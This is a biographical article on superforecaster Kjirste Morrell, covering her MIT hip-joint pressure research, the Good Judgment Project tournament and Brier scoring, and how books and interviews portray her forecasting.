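# Kjirste Morrell: from mechanical engineer to Good Judgment superforecaster

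## Who Kjirste Morrell is and what "superforecaster" means

Kjirste Morrell is a mechanical engineer with a doctorate from MIT who has forecast world events for Good Judgment Inc., a company that sells forecasts and forecasting training. She started as a volunteer in the 2014-2015 season of the Good Judgment Project (GJP), a university research team in a tournament that US intelligence funded. The psychologist Adam Grant later featured her in his book *Think Again* (2021). Good Judgment places her "consistently at or near the top" of its superforecasters for accuracy, but it sells her forecasts and gives no scores to support the claim. *Kjirste Morrell Interview*, an episode of the NonProphets podcast, also introduces her as a superforecaster, as are the show's hosts.

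### The tournament

In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences report argued that US intelligence agencies should systematically track the accuracy of their analysts' probability judgments. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, responded with a forecasting competition that ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams entered. Each could recruit people and combine their answers however it liked, and the most accurate team won. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project (GJP), from the University of Pennsylvania. *Superforecasting*, a Harvard Business Review article by Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), reports that the whole effort involved more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions.

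IARPA chose the questions, and each had a deadline and an outcome that anyone could check afterwards. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives examples from the first two seasons. Would Bashar al-Assad remain president of Syria through January 31, 2012? Would China have a significant outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012, where "significant" meant at least 20 people infected and five casualties? Forecasters answered with a probability and could change it as often as they liked until the question closed. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, but one ran for two days and another for 418.

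Volunteers chose which questions to answer, but they had to attempt at least 25 in a season to be paid. They received $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of how well they did. They needed a bachelor's degree to enter and had to take about two hours of psychological and political-knowledge tests. In those early seasons, 83% of participants were men and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, so Morrell's schooling would not have stood out.

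*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that GJP won in each of the four years. The first two wins deserve more weight than the last two. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year, and from then on GJP competed against control groups, intelligence analysts and set benchmarks. Morrell signed up after the other groups had lost their funding.

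### The Brier score

IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, which meteorologists also use. The score is the sum of the squared errors across a question's possible answers. Each error is the difference between the probability the forecaster gave an answer and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer turned out to be true and 0 if it did not. On a yes/no question the two squared errors are equal, so the score is 2(p − y)², where p is the probability given to "yes" and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2.

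Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance of happening, and so a 20% chance of not happening. If it happens, both probabilities are off by 0.2, and the squared errors add up to a score of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If it doesn't happen, both are off by 0.8, and the score is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28, sixteen times as bad. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.50 each time.

Because the errors are squared, a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting exactly what she believes. If she thinks the chance is 80% and says so, she can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. Claiming certainty to look bold raises her expected score to 0.40, and saying 50% to look careful raises it to 0.50. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, uses the same arithmetic to illustrate the tournament's scores. A person who is 80% confident and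 right 80% of the time scores 0.32, roughly the middle of the field. One who is 93% confident and right 93% of the time scores about 0.13, close to the very best.

Anyone comparing published scores should check which version of the formula they use, because a one-sided version that counts only the "yes" half gives numbers half as large. Even the project's leaders have mixed the two up. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) write out the two-sided sum for a 60% forecast that came true but give the answer as 0.16 instead of 0.32.

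GJP scored forecasters for each day a question was open, then averaged the daily scores. If an event happened, a forecaster who had given it a 60% chance for the first half of that period and 90% for the second would score 0.32 on each of the earlier days and 0.02 on each of the later ones, for an average of 0.17. Forecasters therefore got better scores if they changed their minds in the right direction early.

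### How the project picked superforecasters

At the end of each season, GJP ranked its forecasters and gave the top 2% the title of superforecaster. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, stress that rank was the only measure the project used. A season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. GJP ranked most forecasters by their Brier scores. It ranked those it had assigned to prediction markets, where forecasters trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, by their winnings. The researchers give the 2% figure consistently in their own papers. In April 2014, NPR described one superforecaster as in the top 1% of 3,000 forecasters (quoted in Campbell 2015), but that was her own standing and fits a 2% cut-off.

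After the first season, the project grouped the winners into five elite teams. Their members shared news and argued over each other's rationales, the written reasons behind a probability. Other volunteers also worked in teams, of roughly 10 to 15 people according to Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, but the members of those teams had not been chosen for accuracy.

### Whether their lead was luck

When thousands of people are ranked on something that involves chance, some can reach the top through luck. If luck alone had put the top 2% there, they should have fallen back to the average the next season, and only about 2% of them should have reached the top 2% again, which in a field of 3,000 is about one person out of sixty.

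Roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to a figure Kokotajlo takes from Tetlock's work. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65, so one year's results account for about 42% of the variation in the following year's (0.65 squared). That leaves considerable room for chance and changed circumstances, but luck alone can't explain the results. Mellers and her co-authors report in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) that superforecasters as a group did not regress toward the average as expected, two years in a row, although about 30% of them dropped out of the top tier each year.

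However, this evidence doesn't separate the forecasters' own ability from the effect of their teammates, because the project promoted its best forecasters into elite teams before testing them again. Mellers and her co-authors accept this and conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

Better evidence about skill alone comes from forecasters who were never named superforecasters. Mellers, Stone and colleagues left the elite teams out of their main analysis and followed 743 forecasters through two seasons and 199 questions. Because volunteers could pick easy questions, the researchers compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question. After 25 questions had closed, when the forecasters had tried about 15 each, the researchers identified the best 100 and the worst 100. Over the remaining questions, the two groups' scores still differed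 by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistent people's scores are across questions, was 0.88, where 1 is the maximum and pure luck would give something near 0.

Some of that lasting gap belongs to working conditions. GJP had randomly assigned some volunteers to teams and given some of them training in probability, and both groups did better than those without. But ability and knowledge mattered as well: intelligence and political knowledge each went with accuracy, with correlations of about 0.22. The general standard was also high. The 743 averaged a raw Brier score of 0.30, against 0.53 for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. (That benchmark sits above 0.50 because some questions had more than two answers.)

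Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points made them significantly less accurate, so even the difference between 60% and 64% contained some useful information. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues describe a statistical model that separates the effects of training, teamwork and elite grouping. Over half of the improvement from all three came from less noise, meaning less random scatter in people's judgments. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the three to work in different ways, with training curing biases and elite grouping partly turning up better information.

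None of this tests Morrell individually. Forecasters who joined in 2014-2015 could not earn the title until that season ended, and the tournament had no later season to check whether a newcomer's lead would last.

### Trademark and compliment

In the research papers, "superforecaster" means a person who finished a GJP season in the top 2%. Good Judgment Inc., which holds the word as a trademark, uses it differently. Tetlock and Mellers founded the company in 2015, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* counts nearly 200 "Superforecaster® professionals", who answer clients' questions as a group. Some came from the tournament, and others can qualify through Good Judgment Open, the company's public forecasting site. The company judges those candidates on accuracy, quality and "other factors" that it does not list. This selection may be as demanding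 as the old one, but an outsider cannot check it against a published cut-off. Morrell competed in the project and then forecast for the company.

Outside these circles, people use the word loosely to praise anyone or anything that predicts well. The Gazette applies it to GJP's whole volunteer team, although only 2% of volunteers in any season received the title. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) extends it to software. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with human superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from the humans in accuracy, though the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes that interpretation in *Not So Fast*.

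### The 30% claim

Good Judgment's interview with Morrell quotes Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, who wrote in November 2013 that GJP's top forecasters had performed "about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts". This line is often repeated because those analysts could read intercepts and other secret material. "Better" most likely means a lower Brier score. For example, 30% better than 0.20 would be 0.14.

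Tetlock's own claim, which Kokotajlo quotes, is narrower. He said the project did "25 or 30 percent" better than a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where the traders were professional analysts with classified information. A market price pools the views of many traders, so it is usually harder to beat than the average analyst's forecast.

The other side of the comparison is also less clear than the column suggests. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, originally credited the result to superforecasters. After discussion, it was changed to credit the project's best-performing aggregation method, a formula for combining many people's forecasts. The formula gave extra weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the average away from 50%, so that a pooled 70% might become 90%. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues found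 that it beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%. Some of the margin over the analysts may therefore come from the formula, and the result doesn't show how a single superforecaster would compare with a single analyst with a security clearance.

The safest version of the claim is that GJP's combined forecasts beat the analysts' internal market by a quarter or somewhat more. The figure doesn't measure Morrell's own accuracy, because Ignatius published his column before she made her first forecast for the project.

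## Education and engineering career

Morrell has three degrees in mechanical engineering from MIT: a bachelor's (1984), a master's (thesis submitted in December 1985) and a doctorate (1993). She wrote her master's and doctoral theses under the name Kjirste Lynn Carlson. Both are about pressure inside the human hip joint, and Professor Robert W. Mann supervised them. In 2005 a paper on the same line of research appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) under the name Kjirste C. Morrell. The rare first name, the subject and Mann's involvement make it safe to treat Carlson and Morrell as one person. MIT's catalogue dates the master's thesis a year later than its title page, so it may also be cited as Carlson (1986).

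Mann applied engineering to medicine. According to MIT News (1997), he founded MIT's Newman Laboratory in 1975 and directed it until he retired. He also designed a sizing device that helped surgeons fit replacement hip balls, which they had previously matched to the socket by trial and error.

His hip project was well under way when Carlson joined it. Other engineers had already designed and built the equipment. In her acknowledgements, she credits "the important early work which I was fortunate to inherit" to people who had since left MIT.

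### An artificial hip with pressure sensors

In the hip, a ball at the top of the thighbone fits into a socket in the pelvis, and cartilage covers most of both. If the bone breaks just below the ball, a surgeon can replace the ball with a metal one and keep the natural socket. In June 1984, surgeons gave a 73-year-old woman with this kind of fracture a metal ball that MIT engineers had fitted with pressure sensors. The ball pressed directly on her own cartilage, so the sensors could record the loads that living cartilage bears.

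*Local Pressures in the Human Hip Joint in Vivo* (Carlson, 1985) describes how the device worked. Fourteen sensors sat in small wells in the inner wall of the ball, each under a thin layer of the ball's metal that acted as a diaphragm. When cartilage pressed on the diaphragm, the metal flexed and bent a tiny beam, and strain gauges on the beam turned the bending into an electrical signal. During a test, the woman wore a coil around her leg like a garter, which powered the implant by radio and picked up a full set of readings 254 times a second. When she took the coil off, the implant was virtually the same as a standard one.

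Four of the fourteen sensors barely responded to pressure in tests before the operation. Of the other ten, six gave consistently useful results. Sensors in an outer ring were less useful because they carried little load and often turned out of contact with the cartilage.

The team also pulled on the woman's leg until the ball came away from the socket, to find the sensor reading that corresponded to no pressure. They repeated this at intervals to recalibrate the sensors. Some later readings were still negative, which Carlson explains meant only that a sensor was under less load than it had been during the pull.

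A pressure reading was of limited use unless Carlson knew which part of the socket it came from, since the ball turns as the leg moves. A tracking system therefore recorded the position and angle of the pelvis and three segments of the leg, while a plate in the floor measured the force under the woman's feet. Software combined the three sets of data to calculate which spot on the socket each sensor faced at each instant. The hip angles were accurate to within 2.5 degrees, and changes in angle during a single movement were accurate to within one degree.

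The team took readings in the first weeks after the operation, then in December 1984 and in four months between May and September 1985. Most of the early readings were taken only ten times a second, too slowly to follow quick movements, so Carlson relied mainly on data collected six months or more after the operation. By then the woman could walk, climb stairs and get up from a chair for the tests, and could also jog and hop.

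### Why the readings surprised researchers

After the woman had recovered, pressure in her hip peaked at 5 to 6 megapascals (MPa) when she walked. One megapascal is about ten times atmospheric pressure. The highest reading, 18 MPa, came as she rose from a chair in May 1985, eleven months after the operation. For comparison, *Modeling of the Effect of Subperiosteal Hydrostatic Pressure Conductivity between Joints* (2024) gives the pressure under a tank as about 0.55 MPa and under a stiletto heel as about 13 MPa.

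Laboratory work had not predicted such high pressure. Rushfeldt, an earlier MIT researcher, had tested hips in a simulator, a machine that loads a joint outside the body. The highest pressure he measured was 14.3 MPa, with an undersized ball that hardly touched the socket. A bad fit concentrates the load on a small area, but the surgical team had taken great care to fit the woman's implant properly. As in Rushfeldt's tests, the pressure in the living hip was uneven, with small regions of very high pressure close to regions with much less.

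The speed of loading, which nobody had measured in a living hip before, was also unexpected. It reached 107 MPa per second as the woman stood up from a seat 45 centimeters high, fast enough to raise the pressure from zero to 18 MPa in about a sixth of a second. The fastest loading Carlson recorded had been 38 MPa per second at six months and 85 at eleven, so the speed kept increasing as the woman recovered and moved more quickly. The highest pressures, however, were lower at fourteen months than at eleven.

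Carlson thought the most important result was probably the evidence about muscles. In one test, the heel bounce, the woman rose onto her toes and then dropped back onto her heels. The pressure was higher while she was balancing on her toes than when her heels hit the floor, and it fell over the course of the movement as her muscles relaxed. Muscles that cross the hip pull the ball into the socket, and opposing muscles can tense at the same time to steady the joint, which engineers call co-contraction. Calculations of the force on the hip had left out co-contraction. An estimate of the load on her cartilage based only on the force under her feet could therefore be badly wrong.

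The timing of the peaks supported the same conclusion. Another researcher, Paul, had estimated that the force on the hip peaks at 7% and 47% of the walking cycle, measured from when the heel lands. Carlson found the highest pressures between 16% and 30%. Force and pressure could in principle peak at different times, but she thought it very likely that the average pressure in the joint was also higher at the time of her peak than at either of his.

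Early in the woman's recovery, using a bedpan or tensing her muscles without moving produced pressures in her hip close to those of ordinary walking, so staying off one's feet doesn't necessarily rest the hip.

Researchers still disagree about how cartilage survives such loads. The 2024 modeling paper cites the same figures of 5 to 6 and 18 MPa and describes such pressures as more than cartilage should structurally be able to bear regularly. It refers to over two dozen theories of how joints manage it. One explanation, given in Physics Today, is that pressurized fluid in the cartilage's pores helps carry the load. The high spots where the solid surfaces meet bear the whole load only after that pressure drains away.

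### How far to trust the 18 MPa figure

Carlson had one patient and few sensors, and she wrote that she had found no satisfactory numerical measure of how reproducible the readings were. Repeated walks gave similar curves when overlaid, which she called comforting but "neither concise or precise". Electrical noise was at most 0.35 MPa, too small to be a serious concern for the large readings.

Later research supports Carlson's walking figures better than her record of 18 MPa. In *Hip joint contact pressure and force* (2023), Dantas, Gonçalves and colleagues reviewed 16 studies, 15 of them on cadavers. Average peak pressures in hips with normal anatomy ranged from 2 to 9.3 MPa. Carlson's walking readings fall in the middle of that range, while 18 MPa is nearly twice its upper limit. However, the review excluded studies that used implants like hers, and most of the cadaver researchers had removed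 the soft tissue around the joint. Cadavers have no working muscles, so if Carlson was right about muscles, cadaver studies should miss the highest pressures. Their lower readings are consistent with her explanation but don't prove it. Dantas and colleagues also caution that the patients with instrumented implants were older, and that the sensors measured metal pressing on cartilage, whereas in a natural hip cartilage presses on cartilage.

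### The papers and the doctorate

The team of engineers and doctors that discovered the high pressures published its first results in PNAS in 1986. The lead author was W. A. Hodge, a doctor at Massachusetts General Hospital whom Carlson thanks in her thesis for his medical perspective. Carlson and Mann were among the co-authors. Carlson's master's thesis gives a long account of her share in the discovery.

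Her 427-page doctoral thesis, *Human hip joint mechanics* (Carlson, 1993), is much broader. It investigates how replacing the ball of the hip affects the joint, and combines pressures from living hips with pressures from laboratory tests. This follows up a recommendation she made at the end of her master's thesis, for more comparisons between the implant's readings and results from MIT's hip simulator. She had made very few herself because converting the simulator's data was so laborious.

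The 2005 PNAS paper, published twelve years after her doctorate, reported readings from a second patient with an instrumented implant. The pressures covered similar ranges in both patients, up to 5 or 6 MPa in walking and as high as 18 MPa in other movements. With only one patient, the high readings could have come from an unusual way of moving or a quirk of the implant. The second patient's readings make both explanations much less likely, although two people are too few to show how much hip pressures vary across the population.

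### Shoes, wheelchairs and the Segway

Much less is public about Morrell's engineering work outside the university. In *Think Again*, Adam Grant mentions her work on shoe design and robotic wheelchairs. The description of NonProphets' *Ep. 93* (2021) adds that she worked on the Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle, at DEKA Research, inventor Dean Kamen's company. In that interview, the hosts asked her about forecasting from an engineer's perspective and about her time at DEKA.

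These accounts describe the kinds of machine she worked on, but not her job titles, dates or specific contributions. The podcast's description connects her with DEKA only through the Segway, so it is not evidence that she did the wheelchair work there too. All three products are related to her research, since each has to suit the way a human body stands or moves, but there is no record of whether her hip studies led her to those jobs.

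### What she took from engineering into forecasting

When Good Judgment asked Morrell how science and engineering had most helped her as a forecaster, she first said that the subject matter of her background was "not relevant at all" to the forecasting questions. This is plausible, since knowledge of cartilage does not help a forecaster judge whether a president will stay in office.

She thought her working habits had helped. As an engineer, she had often taken over projects she knew nothing about. Starting from zero brought "a very uncomfortable lost feeling", but she had learned that it wouldn't last long, and she enjoyed getting to know a new topic. She also described herself as good at research and at digging into unfamiliar material.

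Her other habit is to pay attention to data and change her understanding of a system or situation as information comes in. She said she thinks this comes from engineering and that it helps in forecasting too.

Morrell herself drew the connection between engineering and forecasting, in answer to a question that invited her to find one. No one has tested whether engineering made her a better forecaster. Her master's thesis does at least show her building on other people's work and revising an explanation to fit new data, long before she made a forecast for the Good Judgment Project. She took over a hip study that others had begun, and when the readings disagreed with existing estimates of when and how heavily the joint was loaded, she gave muscles a larger role in the explanation.

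Both habits also suit the Good Judgment Project. Its questions covered so many subjects that almost any volunteer would have had to learn many of them from scratch, and its daily scoring favored people who did so quickly.

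## Joining the Good Judgment Project and working as a superforecaster

Morrell came to forecasting through a story about the Good Judgment Project that aired on NPR, the US public radio network, in the spring of 2014. Inkling Markets' *So You Think You're Smarter Than a CIA Agent* (2014), a blog post from a company taking part in the project, dates the broadcast to the morning of April 2.

The story featured Elaine Rich, a superforecaster in her 60s. The Washington Times (2014) quotes her as saying, "I'm just a pharmacist." According to the passages Campbell reprints from NPR's article, Rich had not expected to be much good at predicting world events. She knew little about international affairs and had not taken much math in school.

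Morrell told Good Judgment that she couldn't remember whether the interview with Rich or someone telling her about it first caught her interest. Her husband suggested she would be good at forecasting. She was curious, so she signed up.

NPR's article ended with the news that the project would soon recruit for a fourth season. Campbell, an actuary who joined after hearing the same story, says she pre-registered and then took an online quiz. It had some reasoning problems and questions on geopolitics, which she thought most news junkies could answer easily. Morrell has not described her own entry, but she joined the same season and probably took a similar quiz.

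### The first questions

The season ran from August 22, 2014 to June 10, 2015, and had 137 questions. When Morrell saw them, her first thought was "What have I gotten myself into!" One question was whether Russia would officially annex any more Ukrainian territory before January 1, 2015. Others were whether the World Health Organization would report a confirmed case of Ebola in a European Union country before June 1, and whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by the same date.

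Campbell at first kept to subjects she thought she understood, but came to believe that this was losing her points. She found that a few internet searches were often enough to improve on a 50/50 guess.

### Rating other people's reasons

GJP placed Morrell in an unusual experimental group. Its members made their own forecasts, then read other people's rationales on the same questions and rated their quality. They could then revise their forecasts.

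Good Judgment doesn't name the study this group was part of, but it was very probably GJP's accountability experiment, which ran that season. For that experiment, GJP had a separate group of forecasters, the raters, grade other forecasters' written reasons, following the procedure Good Judgment describes. The experiment's other groups don't match this description, because people who worked alone couldn't see anyone else's reasons and people in teams shared theirs with teammates.

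The researchers wanted to know whether people forecast better when judged on their results or their reasoning. They randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to be judged only on accuracy, only on the quality of their reasoning, or on both equally. Of these forecasters, 634 worked alone and 1,216 worked in teams.

The reasoning grade ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from counting habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they put in their comments. The other half came from the raters, who scored comments from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). They considered how much a comment helped with their own forecasts and how well its writer had applied the project's training. The raters had also taken this training, which taught forecasters to check how often similar events had happened in the past, adjust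 their forecasts as time passed and review their mistakes.

GJP hid each writer's name and probability from the raters. Each comment received almost eleven ratings on average, and the researchers corrected for raters who were unusually harsh or generous.

In one of the researchers' examples, forecasters estimated the chance that anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over part of Syria before March 1, 2015. One forecaster put it at 15% and wrote, among other reasons, that a no-fly zone would require either the Syrian government's cooperation or the destruction of its air defenses. A rater who had said 30% read this comment and four others, rated it a 4, and lowered their own forecast to 15%. No one announced a no-fly zone, so the change cut the rater's Brier score for each remaining day from 0.18 to 0.045.

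### What the experiment found

The people judged only on accuracy made the best forecasts. The average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.28, compared with 0.30 for those judged on both accuracy and reasoning and 0.33 for those judged only on reasoning.

However, the people judged on reasoning were more persuasive. Raters changed their forecasts 10.6% of the time after viewing one of this group's comments, compared with 8.2% for comments by people judged on accuracy. These changes made the forecasts more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group the comment came from. Some of those forecasts might have improved without the comment, because forecasts generally get better as a question nears its end.

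If Morrell was a rater, she would have seen many comments that gave her no reason to change her forecast, and a minority that led her to change it, usually for the better.

A participant describes what looks like the same arrangement in a discussion under Zarncke's *Summary of my participation in the Good Judgment Project* (2015), a post on the forum LessWrong. This person could read "tips" from people in a discussion forum that was closed to their own group, and GJP had told its raters to treat the comments as "tips". One question was whether Quebec would hold a referendum on its affiliation with Canada before the end of 2014. The participant searched the news, found almost no sign of one and forecast 5%. They then read tips explaining that the only party pushing for a referendum was unpopular and had no leader, and that organizing one would take time. The participant lowered the forecast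 through October and kept it at 0% for the last two months. Their final score on the question was half the group's, which was already very low.

### The habit she kept

Morrell said she wasn't sure how the experiment had influenced her later forecasting, but she offered one possibility. From the start, she hadn't known whether other people were reading and rating her own forecasts, so she got into the habit of outlining her thinking and setting out evidence in a way someone else might be able to follow. She said this makes her thinking clearer and sometimes changes her conclusion.

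By this account, she learned more from imagining a reader than from rating other people's work. She also advises other forecasters to reason step by step "as if you were explaining it to someone else".

The experiment gives her some support. More accurate forecasters tended to write comments that raters found more useful, though the correlation was modest, at about 0.27. But rewarding people for good explanations did not make them better forecasters, since those judged only on reasoning did worst. Perhaps careful people explain and forecast well, without the first causing the second. The experiment also tested something a little different from Morrell's habit, because its forecasters wrote for a grade, while she describes writing as a way to check her own thinking.

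### How she earned the title

Morrell could have earned the superforecaster title no earlier than June 2015, when the season ended. Public accounts of her career don't include the date she earned it, her Brier score or her final rank. It is also unclear from them whether she qualified through the tournament or later through Good Judgment Inc., though she competed in the right season for the tournament route.

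In the LessWrong discussion, the participant who read "tips" wrote that the top-ranked forecaster in their group was "morrell". Some of the season's last questions were still open but due to close within days. The forecaster may have been Kjirste Morrell, since the surname and season match and the group's access to tips resembles what Good Judgment says about her group.

This may well be Kjirste Morrell, but nobody has confirmed it, and other people share the surname. The size of the ranked group is also unclear. First place is in the top 2% only if the group has at least 50 members, and Campbell describes seeing her rank within a small group. Zarncke, who could also read other people's comments but not their forecasts, saw a different name at the top. The participant concluded that the two of them were probably in different groups, or that GJP was showing people different rankings as part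 of the experiment.

According to AFCEA, a US defense and intelligence association, the tournament's data set contains millions of forecasts from all four years and is publicly available through Harvard's Dataverse, an online archive. Researchers can use it to score forecasters, but they would need to know which forecasts were Morrell's to find her result.

### Her record at Good Judgment Inc.

Morrell went on to forecast for Good Judgment Inc. as one of its professional superforecasters. The company published an interview with her around the time of Adam Grant's 2021 book, and her NonProphets episode dates from May 2021. Both are too old to confirm whether she still forecasts for the company in 2026.

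Good Judgment says Morrell is consistently at or near the top on more than one measure of accuracy, which it calls especially impressive because the other superforecasters are already so good. This praise is also advertising, since the interview it appears in ends with an invitation to schedule a consultation about Good Judgment's monitoring tool, custom forecasts and training.

The claim may still be true, since the company scores its forecasters and should know how she ranks. To check it, an outsider would need her average score, her colleagues' scores on the same questions and the number of questions. Good Judgment does at least ask her about a forecast she got wrong, on the 2016 presidential election, and about how she did in 2020.

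### The 2020 election and the median rule

Morrell said her score on the 2020 US election questions was near the superforecaster median, partly because she had stopped forecasting most of them for much of the year while she worked for candidates she supported. She received the group's median score for the days she missed.

For example, suppose a question is open for 100 days. A forecaster takes part on 20 of them and averages a Brier score of 0.10, far better than the group median of 0.30. On the other 80 days she makes no forecast and receives the median. Her score for the whole question is (20 × 0.10 + 80 × 0.30) / 100 = 0.26, which looks only a little better than the median.

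If she had instead forecast badly on her 20 days, averaging 0.50, her final score would have been 0.34. The gap between an excellent forecaster and a poor one thus shrinks from 0.40 to 0.08.

Morrell's result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate her election forecasts were. They could have been better or worse than her colleagues' and still left her near the middle. She said only that her absence partly explained the result, and her scores for the days she took part are not public.

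GJP had used a similar rule in at least some of its groups. The LessWrong participant reported that anyone who skipped a question received the median score of the group members who had answered it. Forecasters therefore had to beat the median to gain an advantage, and picking easy questions didn't help because everyone else would score well on them too. The participant did badly on four hard questions, with Brier scores of 0.5 or more, but the group did worse by 0.07 to 0.15, so those questions considerably improved the participant's overall standing.

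If Good Judgment applies this rule to all its questions, missed days pull a forecaster toward the middle of the rankings, and someone who seldom takes part will struggle to stay near the top. The consistently high rank for which the company praises Morrell would then suggest that she forecast often as well as accurately.

### Covid-19

During the pandemic, Good Judgment's superforecasters predicted the numbers of cases and deaths, when vaccines would become available, and how quickly the United States and other countries would distribute them. Only a handful had expertise in public health or related fields.

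Morrell said she looked at the data often, read other groups' forecasts, and considered how people were behaving and how she expected them to behave. She relied most on daily case counts and the test positivity rate, the share of tests that come back positive. The two are more useful together. If a city doubles its testing and finds twice as many cases, the positivity rate stays the same, and the rise in cases may reflect the extra tests rather than faster spread. If the positivity rate also rises, the virus is more likely to be spreading.

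She said one of the main difficulties was that cases kept rising and then falling, and a forecaster had to recognize when the trend turned. Someone who only extends the latest trend will do well for weeks and then be badly wrong when it reverses.

Good Judgment asked Morrell why the superforecasters' combined forecasts had "often been more accurate than the output of epidemiological models". It gave no scores to support this. She suggested that the group worked much like an ensemble model, which combines the results of several models. The superforecasters took various approaches, and each worked better at some times than at others.

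That explanation is reasonable, but Morrell's method complicates the comparison. She read other groups' forecasts before making hers, and if those included the epidemiologists' models, the superforecasters' answers already contained some information from the models. They could have started from a model's prediction and adjusted it for people's behavior or the latest case counts. Beating the models this way would still be useful to a client, but it wouldn't show that forecasters without medical training could have done as well on their own. The company also hasn't published Morrell's individual Covid-19 scores.

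### A report on AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, thanks Morrell and 25 other people for their comments. It describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether artificial intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, to find out why they disagreed.

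The acknowledgment doesn't show that Morrell was among the nine superforecasters on the skeptical side, which had 11 participants. The report thanks its participants separately, without naming them there, and people can comment on a study without taking part. None of the study's forecasts can be attributed to her, including the skeptics' median estimate of a 0.12% chance of catastrophe.

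## How books and interviews portray her forecasting

The best-known portrait of Morrell is a few paragraphs in Grant's *Think Again* (2021), in a chapter about people who enjoy having their beliefs challenged. The chapter opens with a Harvard study in which a law student aggressively attacked undergraduates' personal philosophies. Many of the students found it agonizing, but a few called it fun. Most of the participants have never revealed their identities, so Grant looked for other people who enjoy being challenged and found the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two forecasters, Jean-Pierre Beugoms and Morrell.

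When he asked Morrell what made her so good at forecasting, she said, "There's no benefit to me for being wrong for longer." She added that it was much better to change her beliefs sooner, and that she liked the surprise of a discovery. Her first point is true of the Good Judgment Project's daily scoring, which favored people who moved their forecasts in the right direction early.

Grant concludes that Morrell no longer feels pain at being wrong and has come to enjoy it. He compares this to Pavlov's dog learning to salivate at a bell, arguing that being wrong can become enjoyable if it keeps leading to the right answer.

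### What she enjoys about being wrong

When Good Judgment asked Morrell whether she actually enjoyed being wrong, she said, "I don't enjoy being publicly wrong," especially when she finds out afterwards that her reasoning was flawed. She does enjoy discovering a different and perhaps better way to think about something, which she compared to turning a jigsaw piece around and seeing how it fits. Correcting her own first idea feels different to her from having someone else point out a mistake.

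It matters when a forecaster learns she was wrong, as well as how she feels about it. If she first expects a president to fall, then reads further and decides he will survive, her error was private and she can still use what she learned. If she finds out only when the question closes, it is too late to help her score. Morrell's words to Grant fit the first case, but his talk of erasing the pain of being wrong applies them to both. Morrell also told Good Judgment that she has usually done well on forecasts when her thinking led her somewhere new, though she gave no figures.

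"The joy of being wrong" seems to be Grant's phrase rather than hers. In the chapter, he first applies it to Kahneman, who grinned when one of Grant's findings contradicted his expectations. The book's publisher, Penguin Random House, uses the phrase in its advertising. Good Judgment also had a stake in the book's success, since it ran a six-month public forecasting contest with Grant, *Think Again with Adam Grant*. It published Morrell's reservation anyway, which is a good reason to prefer her version to the slogan.

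She discussed the phrase again on the NonProphets podcast, in an episode Robert de Neufville and Scott Eastman recorded with her on May 14, 2021. According to the episode description, they spent about five minutes on what she meant by it and about fifteen on how to combat bias. They also discussed the value of comments on forecasting questions and how many people will have set foot on the moon by 2030. The description doesn't include her answers. One of the former hosts writes in the notes to a later reunion episode, Telling the Future's *NonProphets Holiday Reunion Special*, that the old episodes are no longer online, but offers to try to find copies for anyone who asks.

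### Do people who change their minds forecast better?

Grant uses Morrell and Beugoms to illustrate a general claim that the best forecasters update most often, meaning that they change a forecast in response to new evidence or a better argument. The main test of this idea comes from the Good Judgment Project. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 of the project's forecasters, who worked alone on 481 questions over the four seasons.

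The researchers measured how often people changed a forecast, how far they moved it each time and how often they re-entered the same number. For example, a forecaster might start at 25%, enter 25% again, rise to 45% and then drop to 9%. That counts as three distinct forecasts and one confirmation, with an average change of 28 percentage points. They measured these habits on a random half of each person's questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half, so a lucky run on a few questions couldn't produce the result by itself.

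Frequent changes and small changes both went with accuracy. The researchers divided forecasters into four groups, according to whether they were above or below the median on each habit:

| Typical pattern | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent changes | 0.29 |
| Large, frequent changes | 0.37 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 0.39 |
| Large, infrequent changes | 0.43 |

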